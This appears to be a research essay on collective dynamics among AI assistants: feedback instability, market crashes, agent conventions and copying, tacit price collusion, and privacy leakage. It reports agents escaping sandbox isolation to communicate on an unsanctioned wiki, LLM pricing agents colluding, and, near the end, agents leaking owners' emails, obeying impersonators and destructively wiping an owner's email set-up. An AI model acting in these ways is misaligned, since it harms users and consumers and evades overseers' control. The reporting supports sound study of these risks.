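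The staggered timing also matters. Suppose every assistant instead reviews its booking at eight each morning, using the previous day's figures. The distance from balance is multiplied by −k every day, so any k above 1 is enough to make the swings grow. If k is 2 and the Anchor is one point too full on Monday, it is two points too empty on Tuesday, four too full on Wednesday and 16 too full by Friday. Proactive assistants often run on a schedule, and many people would pick the same hour for a morning check.

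### How diversity restores stability

At much longer delays, the swings can become chaotic. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman proposed rewarding the agents whose strategies work, so that more agents adopt those strategies. In their model, this turned a nearly uniform population into a diverse one and stopped the chaos, although one might expect rewards to make every agent copy the same strategy.

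Youssefmir and Huberman give an example with 100 strategies, each using information of a different age. The unit of time is the average interval between an agent's decisions. At the start, 99 percent of the agents used information 5 units old. The other strategies used older information, up to 45 units old. With these payoffs, k is about 3.4 and the critical delay is about 0.57 units, so even the newest information was almost nine times as old as the critical delay. Agents switched strategies at random moments, choosing each one with a probability equal to its users' share of the total payoff. The number of agents at each resource fluctuated chaotically at first and then settled down.

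Roughly, assistants do better when they are out of step with the rest. When most have rushed to the Bell on old news, those acting on news of a different age are more likely to be at the half-empty Anchor. Others see them do better and adopt their way of choosing, which breaks up the crowd. No agent has to understand the system or care about its stability. Self-interest stabilizes the market here, whereas in the restaurant game it led both assistants to hold too many tables.

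When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, long quiet periods alternated with sudden bursts of instability. Many different mixtures of strategies keep the market stable, so in quiet times nothing holds the population to any one of them. Agents keep switching strategies, so the mixture drifts at random and occasionally becomes unstable. During the burst that follows, out-of-step strategies become advantageous again, and the market settles. In a smaller simulation, with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching made the bursts shorter but more frequent.

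A large population smooths out the ordinary noise of independent choices, but it doesn't prevent these bursts. Someone who watched the market only during a quiet stretch could easily conclude it was safe.

Varied tastes can also stabilise the market. In another simulation, all 5,000 agents used information 10 units old, but each strategy gave a different bonus to one resource or the other, much as Omar might prefer the Anchor for its vegetables. The market again became stable, with bursts. However, *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* proves that, in an idealised infinite population, adding such preferences moves the balance point and guarantees a worse result than the agents could have had. Giving agents different penalties for switching leaves the balance point where it was, and in simulations it brought stability with nearly the best payoffs under some conditions.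 A cancellation fee that bothers some diners more than others would have a similar effect.

Adding preferences causes a loss only when those preferences are artificial. If Omar really does like the vegetables, sending him to the Anchor serves him well and provides stability without that loss.

### Learning that never settles

Agents that learn from experience can keep a system from settling even when each immediately sees what the others do, because each is learning about opponents who are also learning.

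Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 with two players of rock-paper-scissors. A common model of such learning gives each player a probability for every move and raises it when that move does better than the player's average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff),

where xᵢ is the probability of move i. The payoff of rock depends on how often the opponent plays scissors, and the opponent is adjusting that by the same rule. In equilibrium each move has a probability of one third. As *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* summarises the result, the players' path can be simple or complex depending on where they start, and when one player's gain is the other's loss, learning can be chaotic.

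This chaos is fairly harmless to the players. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) explains that they stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, by a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and keep returning almost exactly to where they began. Each player's average winnings over time match what the equilibrium would have given, so the averages alone would not reveal the chaos.

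The 2025 paper's own model is more worrying. Its agents share common resources and have closely aligned interests, but they learn in steps of a fixed size and so can overshoot, like the assistants that all check at eight o'clock. The result can be chaos in which they persistently miscoordinate, waste the resources and do worse than in equilibrium, even on average. Aligned interests don't prevent this, because it comes from how the agents adjust to one another.

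*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) examines how players learn in a large number of games with fixed payoffs drawn at random. Some games settled at a single equilibrium, some had several equilibria, some cycled and some were chaotic. The paper also works out the conditions under which learning settles down in games with very many possible moves. The range of these conditions shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

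Random payoffs are an extreme assumption, because they mean that Ruth's choice of starter could make a stranger's evening worse as easily as better. In real markets, most people's choices barely affect most others, and where they do, the effect is usually simple, such as leaving one fewer table available. The result is a good reason not to assume that a large population will converge, but it can't be used to estimate how often real assistants would behave chaotically.

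### The crash of 1987

The most experience with programs that react to one another comes from financial markets. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. Najib attributes part of the collapse to simple feedback loops among automated trading systems, which were then new.

One such loop came from *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that large investors used to limit their losses. A computer model told the investor to hold fewer shares, or to sell futures on them, as prices fell. For one fund this is prudent. If many funds do it, their sales lower the price further, and the same model then tells them to sell more. Suppose a fall of 1 percent triggers enough sales to lower the price by another g percent. The total fall is then

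1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g) percent.

If g is 0.5, a fall of 1 percent becomes 2 percent, and if g is 0.9 it becomes 10 percent. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, as with the booksellers, and the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash to blame on portfolio insurance. Share prices fell around the world that month, including in countries where hardly anyone used it.

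### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint investigation that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the investigation among its documents, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

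Traders had been nervous about Greek debt since the morning. Investigators concentrated on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. By half past two, standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m., a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in share prices. It delegated the sale to a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no instructions about price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

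High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold anything for long, were probably among the first to buy. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and at 2:41 they began to sell. Too few long-term buyers appeared, so the high-frequency traders increasingly sold to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, even though the market hadn't yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

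A simplified calculation shows why this instruction was dangerous. Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands m times within a minute. This adds m to the volume, which causes the program to sell 0.09m more contracts in the next minute. If m is 5, each sale leads directly to 0.45 of another. If m is above about 11, each sale leads directly to more than one other, so the selling keeps growing.

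The price fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:45. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as the price rose, so its sales had forced the price down only in combination with other traders' reactions.

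Meanwhile a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or unacceptable risk. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but when many stopped together, they took most of the buyers out of the market. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers post only because they must always quote something. According to Najib, Accenture briefly traded at a penny a share. Other shares traded at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

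Pausing helped when it stopped everyone in one market for the same five seconds, but did damage when firms paused separately while others kept trading.

### What the traders' records add

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked whether the high-frequency programs malfunctioned that afternoon, using records of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and a larger, slower group as market makers. Both groups buy and sell all day without building up large holdings.

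During the crash, the fast traders responded to price changes in the same way as on the previous days. Within any one second, they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. The market makers had tended to do the opposite on the previous days, but their pattern changed during the crash. The fast traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Holdings of that size were enough on an ordinary day, but the fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts. A test of the fast traders' programs on 5 May would have found them behaving normally, and they behaved in much the same way during the crash.

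The study can't establish that the fast traders caused the fall, because prices and holdings influence each other. It also isn't fully independent support for the official account, which drew partly on an early version of the study.

The companies involved disputed that account. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed, the investment firm widely identified as the seller, pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during its trades and said it was one of about 250 firms active in the sell-off. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's volume, according to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010). But much of that volume was traders passing contracts back and forth, and the official report warns that high volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb.

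Kirilenko and colleagues list several other explanations, including research that found abnormal order patterns in the hours before the crash and a suggestion that the usual link between E-mini and share prices broke down. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, which means placing orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors linked his orders to that day's fall. These explanations can all be partly true, since a small disturbance is enough to set off a feedback loop that is already close to running away, and several people may have contributed to it.

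### From trading programs to assistants

In the delay model, stability depends on how old the information is relative to the time between decisions. Assistants built on language models take seconds or minutes to decide, while trading programs take thousandths of a second, but being slower does not by itself make the assistants stable. Assistants that reconsider every ten minutes using hour-old figures are in the same position as trading programs that react every millisecond to prices six milliseconds old.

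Slower swings do give people time to step in. Five seconds of human attention would have been useless on 6 May, but when a booking market swings over several hours, a restaurant owner has plenty of time to phone somebody. The extra time helps only if somebody is watching. The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, and the prices still reached $23.7 million.

A language model would probably have stopped that loop, because it can estimate what a biology book costs. Eisen attributed the episode to pricing programs that lacked such a check. The Flash Crash would have been harder for participants to recognise, since a fall of a fraction of a percent looks much like any other. Many of the firms that did notice a problem made the crash worse by withdrawing from the market.

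An assistant can also reason about the loop itself. If it sees an hour-old page showing the Anchor full, it may work out that other assistants have seen the same page and gone elsewhere, so the Anchor must now be half empty. This reasoning works if few others follow it, but if thousands do, they all arrive at the Anchor together. An assistant that realises this as well might toss a coin, which would spread the diners evenly if every assistant did the same. But Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one model are bad at choosing differently from one another, even when they try.

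Assistants serve people with different tastes, habits and deadlines, and this kind of variety stabilised the simulated markets. But wherever the model's defaults make the decision, assistants tend to choose alike, which reduces that variety. Hogg and Huberman's cure also required agents to change strategy one at a time, according to what had worked for each of them. When a company updates the model behind a million assistants, it changes their strategies all at once. Even an update meant to make them better at avoiding crowds could raise k for all of them.

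Much of the recent work on instability concerns programs simpler than AI assistants. The 2025 model of shared resources and the 2026 study of delayed responses both involve agents that learn by adjusting numbers and cannot talk to one another. Among experiments with language models, the freight market of Ezaki and colleagues comes closest to a test of instability, because its assistants had a month to react to each other's choices.

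When those assistants could see the truck companies' spare capacity, they saw what was left at the moment they chose, so the delay T was close to zero. The delay model predicts that a strong response does the most good under those conditions. A direct test would be to run the same market with capacity figures that are an hour old, then half a day, then a day, and find the age at which loads begin to swing from one truck company to another. Repeating the test with several AI models, and with assistants that choose simultaneously instead of in turn, would show how much their variety and reasoning protect against these swings.

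## How assistants form conventions, copy one another and collude

In the town with two restaurants, each assistant did best by going where the others weren't, but in many other dealings assistants do better by following the same rule. For example, the four assistants in Ruth's group avoid booking four separate tables if they all expect the one that proposed the dinner to book. A *convention* is a way of acting that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it. Nobody has to announce it, and a large population can arrive at one even if its members deal with each other only in pairs.

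### From chance meetings to a shared rule

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used a naming game to show that conventions can form among AI agents. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from 24 copies of one language model. Each picked a name from the same list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only the results of its own last five meetings. Its instructions didn't mention a population, so no agent was trying to bring about a general agreement.

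In most early meetings, the agents failed to agree on a name. Then one name became more common than the others, and soon every agent used it. This happened by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds, and so did populations that chose among 26 letters.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and 60 percent of the agents use A. An agent that adopts whichever name most of its last five partners used has a 68 percent chance of picking A. Once every agent has done this, A's share is 68 percent, and repeating the rule raises it to 81, 95 and 99.9 percent. Although each agent sees only five meetings, the lead grows until the other name disappears, because the leading name is more likely to be the majority among five partners than to be used by any one of them.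 If the names start level, chance puts one of them ahead.

In the experiment, some names won much more often than others, which chance alone wouldn't explain, and the favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences didn't always account for this. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between Q and M with an empty memory, it picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from tossing a coin. By an agent's third meeting, the figure was 56.3 percent.

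Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to how agents reacted to repeated failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. A developer who tested only an agent's first choice would have found no bias, because the bias appeared only after the agent had dealt with others. The bias is harmless when agents are choosing letters, but a similar one could determine whether buyers' or sellers' assistants usually name the first price. Naming the first price probably helped the sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

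The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always used the other name. The whole population switched once there were enough of these agents, but smaller numbers had little effect. The share needed was as low as 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67 percent for the older Llama 2. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name even when no such agents were added. In a similar experiment with people, published in 2018, the threshold was about 25 percent. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants, but their wide range suggests that a threshold measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

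### Agents that copy what they see

In June 2026, thousands of agents formed conventions that no researcher had arranged. OpenAI was testing them on timed questions about public statistics, each in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it apart from the others. The agents discovered that they could edit a small German wiki from inside their sandboxes, and they used it to share questions and answers. A typical agent was active on the wiki for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki's pages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

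The wiki's server kept every edit, which shows what each agent could have read before it wrote. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found that agents copied what they could see roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among existing pages. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

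For wording, the researchers fitted a simple rule:

probability of writing form A = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ.

Here ρ is the share of form A among the examples on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of writing form A or form B out of habit, whatever the page contains. For terms invented on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question, μ_A and μ_B summed to 0.09 on average, so the agents took these terms almost entirely from the page. For capital letters and number formats, where models have habits of their own, the sum was 0.28.

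This rule does not depend on which form is better, so whoever writes first can set the convention, and an outsider could steer the agents by editing a page, without access to the model. The agents on the wiki had no reason to distrust one another, since they all belonged to one company and faced the same kind of test. Assistants with different principals may be more careful about what they copy.

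Copying can also hold a group to a choice that its members wouldn't make alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought, and asked it to choose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

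P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The lead of the first opinion, m, is 1 if everyone holds it and −1 if nobody does. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

In the restaurant example, with β = 2 and a leaning of 0.2 towards the Anchor, an assistant that sees an even split picks the Anchor 69 percent of the time. A large group that starts evenly split ends up almost entirely at the Anchor. But if nearly all the assistants start at the Bell, the group settles with 94 percent there, even though each assistant leans towards the Anchor. With this β, the leaning would have to exceed about 0.27 for the group to reliably switch to the Anchor.

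For more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, Google's Gemma 3 27B was in the range where a group can get stuck like this. In one test, 35 stubborn agents, a large number for a group of 50, joined the ordinary agents and changed the group's opinion, which stayed changed after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The agents also had no information except one another's opinions, so an assistant that can read the menu and knows what its principal likes should be harder to sway.

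### When copying helps and when it harms

Copying helps when assistants benefit from matching one another, as when they use the same date format or agree on who books the table. It also saves effort if somebody competent has already done the work. On the wiki, copying led the agents to gather on a few pages, where those that needed help could find it.

Copying harms users when they compete for something scarce, such as the last tables at the Anchor, and when it replaces independent judgement. Suppose an assistant that investigates a new restaurant has a 60 percent chance of judging it correctly. If 101 assistants investigate independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If one investigates and the other 100 copy it, the group is right only 60 percent of the time. Ruth might still take the agreement of 101 assistants as strong evidence, although only one of them had investigated.

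Language models may also be bad at choosing what to copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), players guessed locations in search of the highest payoff and could imitate one another. The language-model agents copied more than people did, and more than the standard search programs in the same test. Copying was closely correlated with earning more for two of those programs (0.87 to 0.90), but much less so for the language models (0.25). A better rule would be for an assistant to copy another's choice only when it knows how well that choice turned out.

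### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a much larger field case, with agents belonging to many different people. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, up to 6 October. In several ways, the overall patterns resemble those of human forums. A few posts attract enormous discussions and most attract little. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Votes, however, follow a different pattern from those on Reddit, a human forum with the same layout. Reddit upvotes grow in proportion to comments, while on Moltbook a discussion ten times as long has only about six times as many upvotes.

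Some researchers see this as the beginnings of a society. Lin and colleagues found that agents formed communities around themes such as philosophy and finance. Manik and Wang found that about 18 percent of posts in their sample urged others to do something, yet toxic replies were rare. They took this as a sign that the agents were enforcing norms.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) summarise both findings in *Form Without Function* and are much more sceptical. In the first 40 days, 91.4 percent of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started, whereas people on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of their own. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Almost 98 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

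The agents also do not seem to respond to approval as a reward. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that neither feedback from the community nor dealings with other agents had much effect on what an agent posted later. No lasting leaders emerged. Agents also had little approval to respond to, since 97 percent of comments received no upvotes.

Agents on Moltbook did respond to instructions. Every half hour, a typical agent fetches a file from the platform's server and carries out the steps in it. When the platform changed its posting limits, the agents' behaviour changed at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the platform made it a step in the file. Some apparent conventions among these agents may therefore come from a file they all read.

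Human-looking totals can arise without exchange between agents, as the German wiki helps to show. In a simulation of the wiki by De Marzo and colleagues, each newcomer either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. This was enough to reproduce the way agents crowded onto a few pages, because each visit to a page made it more visible. Attention can therefore become concentrated even if agents ignore what the pages contain. Direct measures of replies and later behaviour are better evidence of whether agents influence one another than the shape of the totals.

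Human involvement makes all these results harder to interpret. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that Moltbook couldn't check whether an agent was acting by itself. De Marzo and colleagues reply that there is too much activity for people to be directing each exchange. That is probably right, but one person could still give 88 agents the same personality, and those agents would then resemble one another without any copying.

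A few busy accounts can also distort the results. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia left out threads flooded with spam, which held about half of the comments they had stored. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues studied a smaller data set in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) and found that 0.9 percent of agents formed a core with a large share of the connections. The median account had written one comment, but one account had written more than 120,000.

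### Why undercutting may not pay

Moltbook's agents need nothing from one another, so they have little reason to watch what the others do. Sellers' assistants have a strong reason to watch one another, because each seller's profit depends on the other's price. *Tacit collusion* means keeping prices high or dividing a market without explicit agreement, as the two petrol stations did.

The figures below come from a market that researchers often use to test pricing programs. Two sellers offer similar products, and each unit costs $1 to supply.

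| Prices | A's profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.75 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | about 41 |
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.29 |

A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. The competitive price is $1.47, the Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet only once. A gains about 7.24 in the first period by cutting its price to $1.66. If B responds by permanently charging $1.47, A does best to charge the same and earns 11.46 less in every later period than it would have without the cut.

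Let δ be the value A places on a dollar of profit in the next period, compared with a dollar now. The later losses are worth 11.46 × (δ + δ² + …), so cutting the price doesn't pay if

7.24 ≤ 11.46 × δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.39. A seller that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it easily passes this test.

The threat works only if B notices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the calculation to a rival that detects a cut with probability ρ. The smallest δ that keeps prices high is then

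7.24 / (7.24 + 11.46ρ).

If B has only a one in ten chance of noticing, this rises from 0.39 to 0.86. Collusion is therefore harder when discounts are secret and easier when prices are public and an assistant can check them every minute. Buyers' assistants could make collusion harder or easier. If they move quickly to the cheaper seller, a price cut wins more customers, but the seller's rival can see the prices they compare just as easily.

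### Experiments with pricing agents

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. The programs punished a price cut for several periods, then gradually stopped. They needed long and costly training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced these programs with GPT-4, which needed no such training. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit without mentioning collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

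Small differences in the instructions changed the prices that agents set. One version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another told it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above $1.47, but the first led to much higher ones, sometimes above $1.92. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more, so avoiding retaliation was at least part of the reason for the high prices.

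Newer models still price above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the reminder about profitability. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit was 27.19, a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a pilot with the same instructions and the more recent GPT-6-Luna to see whether collusion persists once it has formed. The pilot couldn't answer this, because even new agents with no history of colluding didn't price competitively by default.

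Keppo and colleagues looked for conditions that break up high prices, using a small open model from DeepSeek and ten runs of each market.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current period | 10% |
| Two sellers, one unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
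| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Two sellers that both cared only about the current period charged the competitive price. Prices fell when one seller couldn't see the other's, which fits the calculation about detection. Using models of different sizes didn't help buyers, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't help either, and prices approached the competitive level only with five sellers.

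Fish and colleagues had also tried to make their agents less patient by telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but prices hardly changed. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that mildly prefers early profit still has a δ far above 0.39. Keppo and colleagues' impatient sellers had a δ of zero, which means they ignored future profit altogether, and few real firms would tell an assistant to do that.

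Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Cahyono cites an experiment in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. A rule against collusion did not work reliably there when it was only written in the prompt, but it worked when it was enforced.

Most of these experiments measure prices, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone don't prove collusion. Two sellers may both charge $1.92 because each would punish the other for cutting its price, or because neither has noticed that a cut would be profitable. To tell which, a researcher has to make one seller cut its price and see whether the other responds strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. Keppo and colleagues defend measuring prices, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them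 and that nobody can reliably read a model's reasons.

The distinction matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, though not to a driver filling a tank today. If the sellers have misread their market, a better-informed assistant could undercut them and keep the customers it wins. But the assistant would leave its price at $1.92 if it worked out that the others would retaliate against a cut.

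## How private information, errors and hostile instructions spread between assistants

Sellers' assistants can watch one another because prices are public, but the four assistants arranging Ruth's dinner have to share some information from private calendars. If Ruth's assistant reveals nothing, the others can only guess at evenings until one suits her. If it sends them her whole week, they can pick an evening at once, but they also learn that Thursday is her only free evening and that she leaves work early every Wednesday.

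Tom's assistant could use the first fact against Ruth by insisting on an expensive restaurant, since she can't propose another night. Even if no one meant to harm her, it could also pass the second fact to her employer's assistant while handling a later request to find a time when she is in the office.

### CalBench

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by giving each of five assistants a private calendar with 16 slots. The assistants had to schedule five meetings in turn, each involving three of them. Errands already filled most of the slots. Some errands could not be moved, and others carried a penalty for moving them, which varied from errand to errand in half of the 90 tasks. After exchanging messages, each participant wrote the meeting into its own calendar. The meeting counted only if all three chose the same slot and kept their earlier meetings consistent.

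Their measure of privacy starts with an observer who thinks each slot is equally likely to be free or busy. It then adds up how far the messages move the observer's beliefs:

privacy loss = Σ |belief after the messages − 0.5|.

Suppose Tom's assistant doesn't know which of seven evenings Ruth is free. The message "Thursday suits her" makes it certain about one evening, a privacy loss of 0.5. "She is free only on Thursday" leads to the same dinner but makes it certain about all seven evenings, a privacy loss of 3.5.

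Zou and colleagues first ran simple programs without a language model. When participants sent a full list of their costs to one participant, the group scheduled every meeting at close to the lowest possible cost. A program tuned for privacy, which offered at most two slots at a time, had a measured loss of zero but scheduled fewer than half of the meetings.

A language model's beliefs are harder to work out from its conversation, so after each meeting the researchers asked every assistant how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted only changes towards the truth, and a complete change of mind about one slot counted as one slot. They deducted five slots per game because scheduling a meeting always reveals something. The table shows the results for the tasks with varied costs. Lower is better in the last three columns.

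| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness of the burden | Slots disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

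The two models that disclosed the most private information also scheduled the most meetings, but their scheduling rate was only about seven percentage points higher than that of the two that disclosed the least, and they disclosed roughly three or four times as much.

An assistant can also share too little. GPT-5.4 Mini named its free slots about as often as the other models, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the others. The other assistants then had little information for deciding who should move an errand, and the burden fell unevenly. A remark such as "Tuesday would be difficult" would have helped while revealing little. Llama was discreet and the burden was still even, although the cost and fairness figures leave out the meetings that never took place.

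Sending more messages didn't reliably reduce costs. The assistant that spoke first in a meeting disclosed 4.7 slots, compared with 3.8 for those that followed, but didn't get a lower-cost result. Someone who proposes a dinner may therefore give up some privacy.

The calendar entries also had descriptions, such as a clinic appointment, that nobody needed for scheduling. No assistant revealed one in the main test. In a separate set of 504 games, some of which included an assistant told to probe the others, only 35 of almost 37,000 messages revealed a description. But nearly 7,000 messages appeared to tell one assistant about another's availability, and about 1,750 mentioned another's costs or errands. These are rough counts from a keyword search, and arranging a meeting normally involves relaying some free times.

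CalBench's main privacy figures are probably too low, because a separate language model that read the same conversations found about two and a half times as much leakage as the assistants reported. CalBench also assumes that assistants tell the truth about their calendars, so it doesn't measure what happens when one lies to get a better slot.

### Access rules and the Netflix code

Ordinary software protects private data with rules that users can't get around by persuasion. Hylak gives the example of an email service that fetches only the logged-in user's messages. An assistant built on that service can't read a stranger's mail, whatever anyone writes to it.

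This kind of access rule doesn't help when Ruth's assistant talks to Tom's, because Ruth has allowed her assistant to read everything. The assistant decides during the conversation what to mention. Hylak would be happy for a roommate's assistant to ask his own whether he had recently bought dish soap, but he would not want it to ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought, even though both answers come from the same list of orders.

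A developer could write a rule for dish soap, but not for every question a roommate might ask. The assistant could ask for permission each time, but Hylak expects people to tire of the requests and turn them off. He concludes that privacy will depend on the assistants' social skills.

On 19 September 2026, a user announced that their Instinct had asked their sister's for her Netflix code. The post, which said "Now i never have to talk to my family again", drew more than a million views. If the sister shares her account, the request did no harm. But her assistant would need to know whether the request came from her sibling, whether she wanted to share the account, and whether permission she gave last month still applied. An old boyfriend's assistant could send an identical request, and the right answer would probably be different.

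Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these assistants useful also endangers their users. Hylak's partial remedy is to divide the access between assistants. For example, an assistant that hears about someone's mental health might be unable to write to that person's colleagues. This restores a firm limit that doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, but it also means people will have more assistants, which have to exchange information with one another.

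### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happens when people try to exploit an assistant's judgement. The study used six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, an email account, a cloud computer and a memory it could edit. The agents shared Discord chat servers with people and with one another. Over two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests and tried to break the agents. The paper presents eleven case studies, most of them failures, and describes several attacks that didn't work.

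Many of the failures came from confusion over whose orders to follow. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. When one researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number.

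Ash also agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who wasn't its owner. When she pressed it to delete the email containing the secret, it wiped its owner's email set-up, but the email remained on the provider's server. On another occasion, a researcher posed as the owner. Ash noticed this in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher, but not in a new private conversation. There, it deleted its own memory files when the researcher asked.

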